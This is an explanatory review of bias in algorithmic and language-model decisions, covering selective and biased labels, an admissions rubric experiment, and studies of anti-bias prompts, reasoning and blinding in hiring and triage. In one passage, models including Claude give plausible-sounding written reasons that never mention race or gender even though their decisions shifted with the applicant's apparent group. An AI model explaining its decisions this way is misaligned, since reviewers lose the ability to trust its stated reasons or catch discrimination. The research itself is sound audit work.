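The missing outcomes can leave an error rate almost unknown. Suppose an employer hires 100 of 1,000 applicants and 80 of them do well. If none of the other 900 would have done well, the employer hired every good applicant. If all 900 would have done well, it hired 80 of the 980 good applicants. Based on these records, the true positive rate (the share of good applicants who were hired) could be anywhere from 8% to 100%.

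Selective labels can also bias a model in the opposite direction from label bias. If a manager uses interviews to select only outstanding women but accepts ordinary men, the women hired will do better in the job than men with similar résumés. A model trained on those employees' records to predict job performance from résumés will then favour women, while a model trained to predict the manager's hiring decisions will favour men.

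Statistical corrections can help only under strong assumptions. A common approach gives extra weight to the hired people who most resemble the rejected ones, but it can't correct for applicants without a degree if the employer has never hired one. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the decision-makers had no information beyond what is in the records. The problem is harder still when they had unrecorded information, such as an impression from an interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that any model could achieve. When decision-makers had unrecorded information, the data can only narrow these combinations down to a range. To find them exactly,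 the paper assumes that people with the same recorded details were equally likely to do well whether or not someone selected them, and that every kind of person had some chance of selection.

Decisions can also change the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a treatment programme that raises a patient's medical costs while improving their health. In triage, a patient who gets an urgent bed and recovers quickly may later look like a minor case. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

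### Health spending as a measure of health need

The best-known case of label bias concerns a commercial algorithm for choosing which patients with complex illnesses would get extra help, such as more nursing support and appointments. It was not a language model but used insurance claims, and its developers had excluded race from the data. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th percentile.

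The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

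The algorithm predicted spending accurately but underestimated how sick Black patients were, because their care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases may have led Black patients to receive less care. Changing a patient's stated race would not have revealed this underestimate, because the algorithm never used race.

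To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, so no real algorithm could be expected to match it.

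A more practical test was to train new models on different labels. The table shows the share of all costs and chronic conditions that belonged to the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used for training | Share of total costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
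| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best at predicting the label it was trained on, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show which label to use. Changing the label nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients after Obermeyer and colleagues contacted it. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training the algorithm on an index that combined health with cost, and changing nothing else, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

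Doctors' review raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled only slightly, to 19.2% from the 18.3% that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given. Choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

An organization can check for biased labels before it trains a model. The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* are that those who publish medical data should describe who created each label and how, and should highlight labels that depend on individual discretion or on a stand-in such as cost.

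### A known bias in real applications

Employers and admissions offices often have no better label to switch to. Isley and colleagues studied this situation in May 2026 with 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then added a bias of known size:

> recorded score for a man = true score + *Z*
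>
> recorded score for a woman = true score − *Z*

*Z* is a random number with an average of *b*, so men gain an average of 2*b* points over women. The researchers varied *b* from 0 to 2.5. Because they knew the true scores, they could check both how much bias a model picked up and how good its chosen applicants were.

They used an OpenAI model to turn each applicant's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts into embeddings, which together with some other application data came to about 1,000 numbers. They left out gender and other stated demographic details. They then used *ridge regression* to weight these numbers to predict the recorded score, and "admitted" the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions. As the male advantage grew, the share of women admitted fell steeply, reaching almost zero at *b* = 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified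 men replaced better qualified women.

Even without a gender field, the model could penalise women because the embeddings revealed gender. Isley and colleagues measured this with the *AUC*, the chance that, given a randomly chosen man and a randomly chosen woman, a program rates the man as more likely to be male. The embeddings gave an AUC of 99.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their main theoretical result shows how this leads to bias. Let *μ* be the best prediction of the true score from the embeddings, and *ν* the best prediction of the biased score. Let *B*<sub>m</sub> and *B*<sub>f</sub> be the average amounts that the biased labels add for men and women, and let *π* be the probability, judging from the embeddings, that an applicant is a man. As in any paired test, *T*(*X*, m) and *T*(*X*, f) are the male and female versions of an application. Then

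> bias of *ν* = bias of *μ* + (*B*<sub>m</sub> − *B*<sub>f</sub>) × average of [*π*(*T*(*X*, m)) − *π*(*T*(*X*, f))]

The inherited bias is the baseline bias plus the label advantage multiplied by how strongly the text representation reveals gender. This is because the best prediction of a biased score is the best prediction of the true score plus the expected bonus. If the bonus depends only on gender, the expected bonus is *B*<sub>f</sub> + (*B*<sub>m</sub> − *B*<sub>f</sub>) × *π*. Changing an application from female to male raises *π* and therefore the predicted score.

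In this experiment, the label advantage was 2*b*. Changing the gender cues shifted *π* by 0.91 on average, and the baseline bias was −0.64 points, a lean against men. With *b* = 1, the formula gives

> −0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18

so the male version of an application should score about 1.2 points higher than the female version. The biases that the researchers measured in paired tests closely followed the formula.

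When they repeated the experiment with an open-source embedding model, it predicted gender almost as well, with an AUC of 98.2%, but the shift in *π* was only 0.67. With *b* = 1, the labels would add 1.34 points of bias instead of 1.82. A high AUC therefore shows that a model can tell the groups apart, but it doesn't show how much bias the model will inherit.

### How fair labels can produce bias

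The baseline of −0.64 means that a model trained on the true scores still favoured women, though the margin of error was 0.56 points, so the size of this preference is uncertain. Isley and colleagues found little sign that the officers themselves favoured women, which could have explained the result. Among men and women with similar qualifications, men scored 0.17 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

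They think the embeddings were missing relevant facts. Suppose public service adds 2 points to an applicant's score, and 60% of women but only 30% of men have done it. Applicants without it average 10 points, so women average 11.2 and men 10.6. If the embeddings reveal gender but not public service, the best prediction for two applicants who otherwise look the same is 11.2 for the woman and 10.6 for the man. A paired test will then show a bias of −0.6 although every label was fair. If the embeddings also reveal public service, gender no longer improves the prediction, and the bias disappears.

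For a model that adds up weighted features, as ridge regression does, the general formula is

> bias = *s*<sub>1</sub>*α*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*α*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s*<sub>p</sub>*α*<sub>p</sub>

where *s* is the average change in a feature when the auditor changes the applicant's gender from female to male, and *α* is the weight the model gives that feature. A feature contributes only if it changes with gender and the model uses it. In the public-service example, the embeddings' signal of gender does both. Models that also had details of past academic performance, which the embeddings captured poorly, showed almost no baseline bias, as this explanation predicts.

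Reuters reported in 2018 that a hiring tool Amazon had abandoned penalised résumés containing words such as "women's". The usual explanation is that the tool learned from biased hiring decisions. Isley and colleagues point out that a tool that lacked job-relevant facts correlated with gender could have behaved the same way, and the reported behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right.

Missing information calls for better data about applicants, while biased labels call for better labels or a way to limit their influence. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* says that label bias cannot be detected from observational data alone, because a difference between groups may be real or may come from biased labels. It suggests planned experiments, closer checks of some of the records and comparisons with other outcomes.

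### Removing gender from the data

Isley and colleagues first tested three common remedies, all of which try to remove gender and keep everything else.

*Orthogonalization* adjusts the embeddings so that they no longer correlate with gender. Concept editing applies a related idea to a language model's internal activations. If the adjusted embeddings or activations contained no information about gender, any decision based on them would select men and women at equal rates. Suppose 600 women and 400 men apply for 190 places, and the best 190 applicants are 150 women and 40 men. The model would on average select 19% of each group, or 114 women and 76 men, so at least 36 of those 150 women would lose their places to men.

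Orthogonalization removed only part of the information about gender. The models still showed moderate bias in the paired test, and the classes they admitted had lower true scores than classes chosen with the expert criteria described below. Pushing selection rates towards equality could also create legal problems.

*Redaction*, a form of blinding, removes signs of gender from the text before it becomes an embedding. The researchers used a language model to replace "he" and "she" with "they" and names with a placeholder. This makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so the model necessarily passes the paired test. But a program could still predict applicants' gender from the redacted documents with an AUC of 81.3%.

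A model trained on biased scores can use these remaining clues. For example, suppose *b* = 1 and the redacted text suggests a 70% chance that one applicant is a man and a 30% chance that another is. Their expected bonuses differ by 2 × 0.4, or 0.8 points, even if they are equally qualified. The paired test does not detect this because it changes only the signs of gender that redaction removes.

The third remedy, *marginalization*, scores both versions of each application and averages them:

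> final score = *w* × *h*(*T*(*x*, m)) + (1 − *w*) × *h*(*T*(*x*, f))

Here *h* is the original model and *w* is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, such as ½. Since both versions of an application get the same average, the averaged model again passes the paired test. But averaging also removes differences that reflected real qualifications. In the public-service example, an applicant scores 11.2 as a woman and 10.6 as a man, so the average is 10.9 for everyone. This underrates women by 0.3 points on average and overrates men by the same amount.

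The results were similar for the real applications. Averaging generally did better than the other two remedies, but it admitted substantially fewer women than the expert criteria did, and the class was much less academically prepared. Averaging had removed the baseline lean towards women, which had partly made up for what the embeddings missed.

### Scoring expert criteria

Isley and colleagues call the remedy that worked best a *rubric embedding*. It turns each application into a list of scores on criteria that experts consider relevant. The model sees only these scores and some other application data, without demographic details.

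The researchers started with the admissions office's scoring guide, watched officers at work and looked for missing criteria where a preliminary model's predictions differed sharply from the officers' judgments. The final rubric had 396 criteria, of which 335 came from transcripts, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. The criteria included grades in particular subjects, the strength of each recommendation and time spent in different sectors. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini read the documents and filled in the values. The researchers then used ridge regression to fit the weights to the same biased scores as before.

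A program could predict gender from the rubric with an AUC of only 61.7%, and models that used the rubric showed almost no bias in the paired test at any level of male advantage. At every level, they also admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. Those classes were competitive on earlier grades and standardized test scores, but not always the best. Giving the model both the rubric and the ordinary embeddings brought the bias back, because the embeddings still revealed gender.

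The results were similar with other statistical methods and with an artificial advantage for white applicants. The researchers tested that advantage only among domestic applicants and without a paired test.

### Why the worse fit gave better predictions

The ordinary embeddings were more accurate than the rubric when tested against the biased scores, but less accurate when tested against the true scores. Suppose a man and a woman both deserve 14 points, but biased officers give him 15 and her 13. If a model's inputs reveal their gender, it predicts 15 and 13, which match the recorded scores but are each a point off the true ones. Without that information, it predicts 14 for both, which is the true score but a point off each recorded one.

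The general result comes from Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Let *L* be the best prediction of the label from a limited set of facts and *M* the best prediction when the model has additional facts. Let *d* = *M* − *L* be the change that the additional facts make. For any outcome *Y*, the difference in average squared error is

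> error of *M* − error of *L* = average of *d*² − 2 × average of *d* × (*Y* − *L*)

If *Y* is the biased label, the last average equals the average of *d*², and the additional facts reduce the error by that amount. If *Y* is instead the true quality, and *d* is unrelated to it among people who look the same on the limited facts, the last average is zero and the additional facts increase the error by the average of *d*². In the example, *d* is +1 for the man and −1 for the woman, so the additional facts reduce the squared error by 1 when it is measured against the records and increase it by 1 when it is measured against the truth.

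Additional facts do even more damage if they move the prediction in the wrong direction. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of using arrests as a stand-in for crimes committed. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but can make its predictions of crime worse. If people in that neighbourhood commit many more crimes, however, adding it improves both. Additional facts also generally help when the errors in the labels are random and unrelated to anything in the file.

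The researchers tested the idea on a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data. They trained two models to predict medical costs. One used 150 facts about each patient, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size they tested, the model with fewer inputs selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. A better label than cost would still be preferable, but choosing the inputs carefully helped even when the models predicted cost.

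It is hard to know what to leave out, because that depends on the true outcome, which is usually missing. Isley and colleagues instead ask experts what to keep. If officers judge applicants almost entirely on facts in the rubric, the rest of the text adds no information about their true quality, and a model can use it only to predict the bias in the recorded answers.

### What the admissions experiment leaves open

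The experiment favoured the rubric because officers from the same admissions office helped develop the criteria and gave the scores that counted as the truth. Isley and colleagues therefore ran another test using the first-year quantitative grades of students who enrolled in 2024. They biased the grades in favour of men, and the rubric again selected students with higher actual grades than the embeddings did. Grades depend less on the officers' opinions, but they are selective labels because rejected applicants have none.

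The study covers one programme, and in the main experiment the artificial bias depends only on gender. Real officers might undervalue women's work experience but not their grades. The formula for inherited bias doesn't cover that case, because the penalty would depend on the rest of the application.

Building a rubric also takes a lot of expert time. When the researchers used only a random tenth of the features, the paired test still showed almost no bias, but the admitted class was weaker than with the full set. An employer that shortened its rubric to save time and checked only for bias might therefore not notice that the rubric was too short to identify the best applicants. The language model that fills in the rubric may introduce bias too. It gave most criteria nearly the same values for the male and female versions of an application, but some values differed detectably, and the researchers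 didn't repeat this step with another language model.

Leaving out group membership can also be a mistake in medicine, since a triage rubric without age would miss part of the risk to the 67-year-old who hit her head.

Biased labels can distort the weights of a rubric's criteria even when the rubric is complete. Isley and colleagues gave an artificial advantage to applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. Because the rubric included these subjects, the rubric models learned to overvalue them. These models still showed almost no bias in the paired test and admitted more women than the embedding models did. But as the advantage grew, the true scores of the class they admitted fell, eventually below those of the class chosen with ordinary embeddings.

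In that experiment, the researchers knew which weights were wrong because they had distorted the labels themselves. An admissions office can't identify wrong weights this way. If its model gives a lot of weight to leadership experience, this may reflect a past preference for men or a reasonable view of what the programme needs. Isley and colleagues note that there is no consensus on which factors admissions should reward.

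## Instructions, step-by-step reasoning and hiding the group

An admissions office that uses a rubric has to train its own predictor. Many organizations instead send each résumé or triage note to a commercial model, and they control only the prompt and the text. They can tell the model not to discriminate, ask it to reason before it answers, or delete details that reveal a person's group. These remedies are easy to apply, but they can make the decisions worse.

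### What a loss of accuracy can mean

Whether a remedy appears to reduce accuracy can depend on how accuracy is measured. The simplest measure compares a model's decisions with those it made before the remedy. This requires no record of the right answers, so it works even for invented cases. But it counts every change as a loss, including the correction of a biased decision. If the comparison uses correlation, it can also miss important changes. If an instruction lowered every applicant's score by 2 points out of 10, the new scores would correlate perfectly with the old ones, although far fewer applicants would pass the threshold.

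Other studies compare the model with human decisions. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews use *quadratic-weighted kappa*:

> κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the model's level and the nurse's) / (the same average after shuffling the model's levels among the patients)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one level. However, rating a patient too urgent counts the same as rating them not urgent enough. Like any comparison with recorded decisions, kappa is also affected by their label bias.

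Real outcomes, such as whether a scan found bleeding, come closest to what an organization cares about, but they are usually selective labels, meaning that they are missing for people who were not hired or tested.

Researchers who alter a model itself often check its score on a general test. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited models' internal activations and used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, to check whether the edits made the models less capable. A model can keep its score on such a test and still become worse at choosing between applicants.

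### Telling the model not to discriminate

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues tried to remove the biases they had found in Claude 2.0 by adding text to their 70 invented decision questions. Some of the added text said it was important that demographics not affect the decision, with "really" repeated up to four times. One addition said that discrimination was illegal. Another explained that the profile included the person's demographics only because of a technical quirk, and asked for the decision the model would make without them. Others asked the model to think aloud about how to avoid bias.

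The warning about the law and the story about the quirk worked best. Each cut the discrimination score, averaged over seven traits, to about 0.15, and the new decisions had a correlation of about 92% with the originals. A score of 0.15 in log-odds is the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance of a "yes". The questions had no right answers, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the changed decisions were better or worse. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a model could eliminate discrimination by giving everyone the same answer.

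They also found that rewriting the questions in another style, without any instruction about fairness, changed the discrimination score about as much as switching between instructions did. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on prompts.

Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions still work in more realistic prompts. They gave models 111 real résumés of IT workers under names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, one of which came from Tamkin and colleagues. The instructions ranged from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles. When the prompt gave little other context, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models.

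The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 points with a single instruction. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female applicants.

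Part of this increase is probably a ceiling effect. Mistral Small accepted 87% of applicants in the simple setting, so most résumés were too strong for a name to change the decision. In the realistic setting, it accepted 40%, and more applicants were borderline. If those rates are the midpoints between the two racial groups, the difference in log-odds rose from about 0.18 to 0.46. That is a factor of 2.6, while the gap in percentage points grew by a factor of more than five. The added details therefore seem to have strengthened the model's bias as well as causing it to affect more decisions. The larger figure still matters to employers, because real screeners reject many applicants.

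The cause of the gaps is unclear. Karvonen and Marks suspected the diversity statements on Meta's careers page, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted those statements. Because every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, the experiment doesn't show how large the gaps would have been without one.

The models in that study are now more than a year old, but work from 2026 also finds instructions unreliable. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two prompts meant to reduce gender bias in hiring, and neither consistently produced less bias than the original prompt. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women in applications to Japanese companies, and that an explicit fairness instruction didn't stop this. The paper suggests that the instruction fails because the name is still in the prompt and the model infers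 gender from it.

An instruction can create a difference between groups. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small open-weight models on real American mortgage applications. It compared versions of an application from neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups and recorded the reasons the models cited. With the ordinary prompt, the models cited the catch-all "Other" significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and racial group. A mild anti-bias prompt raised this to 35. Llama-3.1-8B cited credit history equally often for both kinds of neighbourhood until a prompt told it to disregard the neighbourhood's demographics. It then cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of 15 combinations of state and racial group. In Illinois, for example, it cited credit history 56.8% of the time for Asian neighbourhoods and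 44.3% of the time for the comparison neighbourhoods.

### Explanations that leave out the person's group

Karvonen and Marks found little support for the idea that asking a model to explain its decision makes it decide more carefully or helps a reviewer notice a bad reason. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap in prompts with Meta's details disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to be strictly selective.

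The researchers then searched the models' reasoning in the conditions that showed bias, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in the reasoning for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent group. Some of those changes may have been random, in which case there was no hidden reason to report. But Claude selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often in that test, so chance can't explain all the changes.

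One of these résumés described an IT specialist with a military background and a degree in electrical engineering. Claude accepted it under the name Tamika Williams, citing transferable government experience, and rejected it under the name Todd Baker, citing his government experience and an outdated format. It had raised much the same concerns about Williams but decided that her strengths outweighed them. A reviewer who read either explanation alone would probably have found it reasonable. The inconsistency shows only when the two are compared, which an employer can't do because it never receives the same résumé under both names.

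A larger test also found no reliable benefit. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, had 18 models judge anonymized résumés from Singapore, with and without giving a short rationale. Asking for a rationale raised the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups from 6.5 to 7.2 points when models compared two résumés, and from 6.3 to 7.2 when they scored résumés one at a time. Some models improved and others got worse, and neither direction was common enough to rule out chance.

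### Four ways of prompting a triage model

Young and Matthews tried all three remedies on the same emergency cases. In the fairness prompt, they told the model to consider only clinical severity and to treat identical presentations identically. In the step-by-step prompt, they told it to go through the complaint, the vital signs and the resources the patient would need before choosing an urgency level. For blinding, they deleted the patient's name, age and gender. The gap in the table is calculated from the published flip rates and directional ratios. A positive number means the model gave the less urgent level to the woman's version more often than to the man's.

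| Model | Prompt | Agreement with nurses (κ) | Flip rate | Directional ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Ordinary | 0.598 | 11.7% | 1.34 | +1.7 |
| | Fairness | 0.601 | 11.7% | 1.10 | +0.6 |
| | Step by step | 0.006 | 11.6% | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| | Blind | 0.584 | 0.5% | 1.22 | +0.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | Ordinary | 0.436 | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 |
| | Fairness | 0.372 | 48.9% | 0.96 | −1.0 |
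| | Step by step | −0.017 | 63.9% | 0.90 | −3.4 |
| | Blind | 0.208 | 63.5% | 0.99 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Ordinary | 0.535 | 12.0% | 2.15 | +4.4 |
| | Fairness | 0.510 | 11.3% | 2.12 | +4.1 |
| | Step by step | 0.359 | 57.5% | 1.35 | +8.6 |
| | Blind | 0.446 | 11.9% | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | Ordinary | 0.496 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| | Fairness | 0.431 | 34.3% | 1.05 | +0.8 |
| | Step by step | 0.366 | 46.9% | 1.04 | +0.9 |
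| | Blind | 0.456 | 13.5% | 0.93 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | Ordinary | 0.458 | 9.9% | 1.11 | +0.5 |
| | Fairness | 0.417 | 38.1% | 0.80 | −4.2 |
| | Step by step | 0.268 | 46.9% | 0.86 | −3.5 |
| | Blind | 0.417 | 4.8% | 0.99 | 0.0 |

The fairness prompt cut Gemini-3-Flash's gap by about two-thirds with no loss of agreement. It had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the largest bias. In GPT-4.1-Nano, it nearly quadrupled the flip rate and produced a gap of 4.2 points against men, about as large as DeepSeek's gap against women. A hospital that added this instruction as a precaution could therefore have introduced a new bias.

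The flip rate of Mistral-Small-3.2 also rose, from 12.7% to 34.3%. Young and Matthews interpret this as greater sensitivity to gender and suggest that the instruction may draw the model's attention to demographics. GPT-4.1-Nano's new lean against men supports this interpretation. But Mistral's flips went almost equally in both directions, so the prompt may just have made its answers less stable. Nobody has tested this by rerunning identical notes with the prompt.

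Step-by-step reasoning lowered agreement with the nurses in all five models. In DeepSeek, it also roughly doubled the gap against women, to 8.6 points. The gap grew even though the directional ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, because the model changed its answer more often, in 57.5% of pairs.

With the step-by-step prompt, Gemini put 93% of cases at level 1, the most urgent. Its flip rate looks unchanged at 11.6%, but a model that assigned level 1 to 93% of notes at random would give two copies of the same note different levels about 13% of the time. Young and Matthews think that listing each risk factor makes models treat each one as a reason for more urgency. An error in extracting the levels from the answers could produce the same pattern. The prompt used numbered steps and the output had a length limit, so a program that took the first number in an unfinished answer would often record a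 1. The raw answers would show whether this happened.

These five models weren't trained to reason before answering, and the audit tried only one step-by-step prompt. Young and Matthews also cite earlier work in which step-by-step reasoning reduced gender bias on general questions. The audit's result is a reason to test such a prompt before using it in triage, but it doesn't show that reasoning always makes triage worse.

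### When both versions are the same text

Blinding deleted the line with the patient's name and gender, the only details that differed within a pair, and changed any remaining pronouns to "they", so the two versions became identical. The remaining flips therefore can't be a response to gender, and they measure how often each model's decision changes when it reads the same blinded note twice.

For Gemini, that floor is 0.5%, so nearly all of its original 11.7% flip rate came from the name and gender. Blinding removed that effect and lowered agreement slightly, from 0.598 to 0.584. It also cut GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate by about half. Mistral, like DeepSeek, changed its answers about as often on identical notes as on the original pairs, so most of its flips on those pairs may also be noise.

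With the patient's details removed, Nemotron-3-Super gave identical notes different triage levels 63.5% of the time, even at temperature 0. That should rule it out for triage, whatever its bias. Before blinding, this noise floor was at most about 44%, because on average a flip rate can't be lower than the noise floor for the same notes. Blinding therefore made the model less stable. Young and Matthews describe blinding's effects across the five models as mixed, but much of that variation is a difference in stability.

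They also draw a conclusion about age that their comparison doesn't support. In a follow-up, they removed the name and gender but kept the age, and found a directional ratio of 1.25 for DeepSeek. When they removed age as well, the ratio was 1.00, so they conclude that the remaining bias comes from age. But they got the 1.00 by comparing two blinded copies, and the 1.25 by comparing a blinded note with the original, which still stated the patient's name and gender.

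Suppose DeepSeek rates a patient of unknown gender as slightly more urgent than a woman and slightly less urgent than a man. It would then tend to rate the originals about women as less urgent than their blinded versions and the originals about men as more urgent, so the ratio would be above 1 even if age played no part. Two copies that kept the age but dropped the name and gender would also be identical, so comparing them should give a ratio near 1.

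A similar problem affects the follow-up on Gemini. Changing only the gender flipped 19.2% of its answers, and changing only the name, for example from one Black woman's name to another's, flipped 18.5%. Changing both flipped 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that the model's answers are more stable when the name and gender match. But they ran the altered notes through a different online service from the originals. All three kinds of altered note had flip rates of 18% to 19%, which a difference between the services could explain.

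### What the remaining text gives away

Blinded texts pass a paired test automatically, as the redacted admissions files did, but real applicants also differ in details that blinding leaves in place, and these often reveal their group. Tan and colleagues wrote 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore, then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. Models identified ethnicity with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of at least 0.925, and gender with at least 0.911. In a closer test, Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone but needed the other details to identify gender. Its F1 score for gender was 0.47 with languages only, 0.77 after activities were added, 0.86 after volunteering was added and 0.98 after hobbies were added.

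An employer could respond by deleting the languages listed on résumés. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this by giving 620 Australian résumés the same language line and varying only the description of the applicant's community work and interests. Nine open-weight models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models.

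Sometimes the software an applicant uses to write a résumé leaves clues to their gender. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, each combined with 40 names. They then removed the names and neutralized gendered job titles. A simple program that counted words still identified whether the model had been given a man's or a woman's name, with an accuracy of 82.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy in distinguishing German from Turkish names was close to chance.

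The main clue was the word for a specialist. The models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term, more often for women, while GPT-4o-mini used forms of *Fachmann* more often for men. The clean-up had merged *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* into one form but left *Fachkraft* separate. Merging all three would probably have removed much of the signal, but someone would first have had to notice the pattern. Applicants can avoid the problem by leaving out their name when they ask a model for help.

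Leininger and colleagues stress that being able to recover a person's gender isn't evidence of discrimination. The evidence on whether screening models act on such clues is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that models most often ranked résumés with Chinese men's details first and tended to rank those with Malay and Indian details lowest. Chen and Xiao, by contrast, found that the minority versions of a résumé scored within 0.13 points of the Anglo version on a 100-point scale.

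Both results could be right. One of Tan and colleagues' measures was how often a group's résumé got the highest score for a job, including ties. With 41 almost identical résumés per job, losing one point is enough to miss the top score. A one-point difference would matter less among real applicants, who differ more, except near the threshold. The Singapore résumés also used deliberately stereotyped details, which gave stronger clues to the applicant's group than most real applications do.

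The way the question is asked can also create a false result. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between two equally qualified applicants, they got an impact ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but most of the models had favoured the first résumé in the prompt. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie, and seven of the nine then did so at least 94% of the time. Their shortlisting test could miss a real bias, because most models accepted everyone and so no gap between groups could appear.

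Karvonen and Marks provide more direct evidence that models can act on a proxy for race. They added one line about membership of a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, but weakening the models' internal signal for race reduced the gap.

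### Deleting information the decision needs

An employer could also delete colleges, languages and hobbies, but some of these are qualifications. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that membership of a robotics club may indicate technical interests, but they give two reasons to think that relevance to the job doesn't explain all their results. First, the ranking of groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. Second, when only the stated language differed, all four models favoured the version associated with Chinese applicants, although none of the advertisements required a language. Still, an employer in a city where three-quarters of residents are Chinese might value Mandarin without listing it as a requirement.

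Separating a proxy from a medical fact is even harder in triage. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) added single sentences about details such as insurance, housing and transport to real emergency records. For about three-quarters of these details, GPT-4o-mini assigned a different urgency depending on whether the sentence was favourable or unfavourable. The model assigned greater urgency to patients who arrived by ambulance. In the hospital's data, White patients were more likely than Black patients at the same triage level to arrive by ambulance, so this could give White patients an advantage.

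Young and Matthews cite this study as evidence that proxies can bring bias back after blinding. But Zhang's prompts still stated each patient's gender, race and age, so the study shows that the model responds to the proxies, but not that the proxies reveal a hidden group. Zhang also treats all the proxies as irrelevant to urgency, which is doubtful, because a nurse has good reason to care that a patient left hospital within the past two weeks or is afraid of a violent partner.

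Blinding the note as in *EQUITRIAGE* would delete the age of the 67-year-old who hit her head but keep the mention of warfarin, which is reason enough to scan her. For a patient of the same age who takes no medication, the blinded note would describe only a minor fall. The first patient's note would also still mention the interpreter from Haitian Creole, which is a proxy for her group but also lets staff know that they are hearing her symptoms second-hand.

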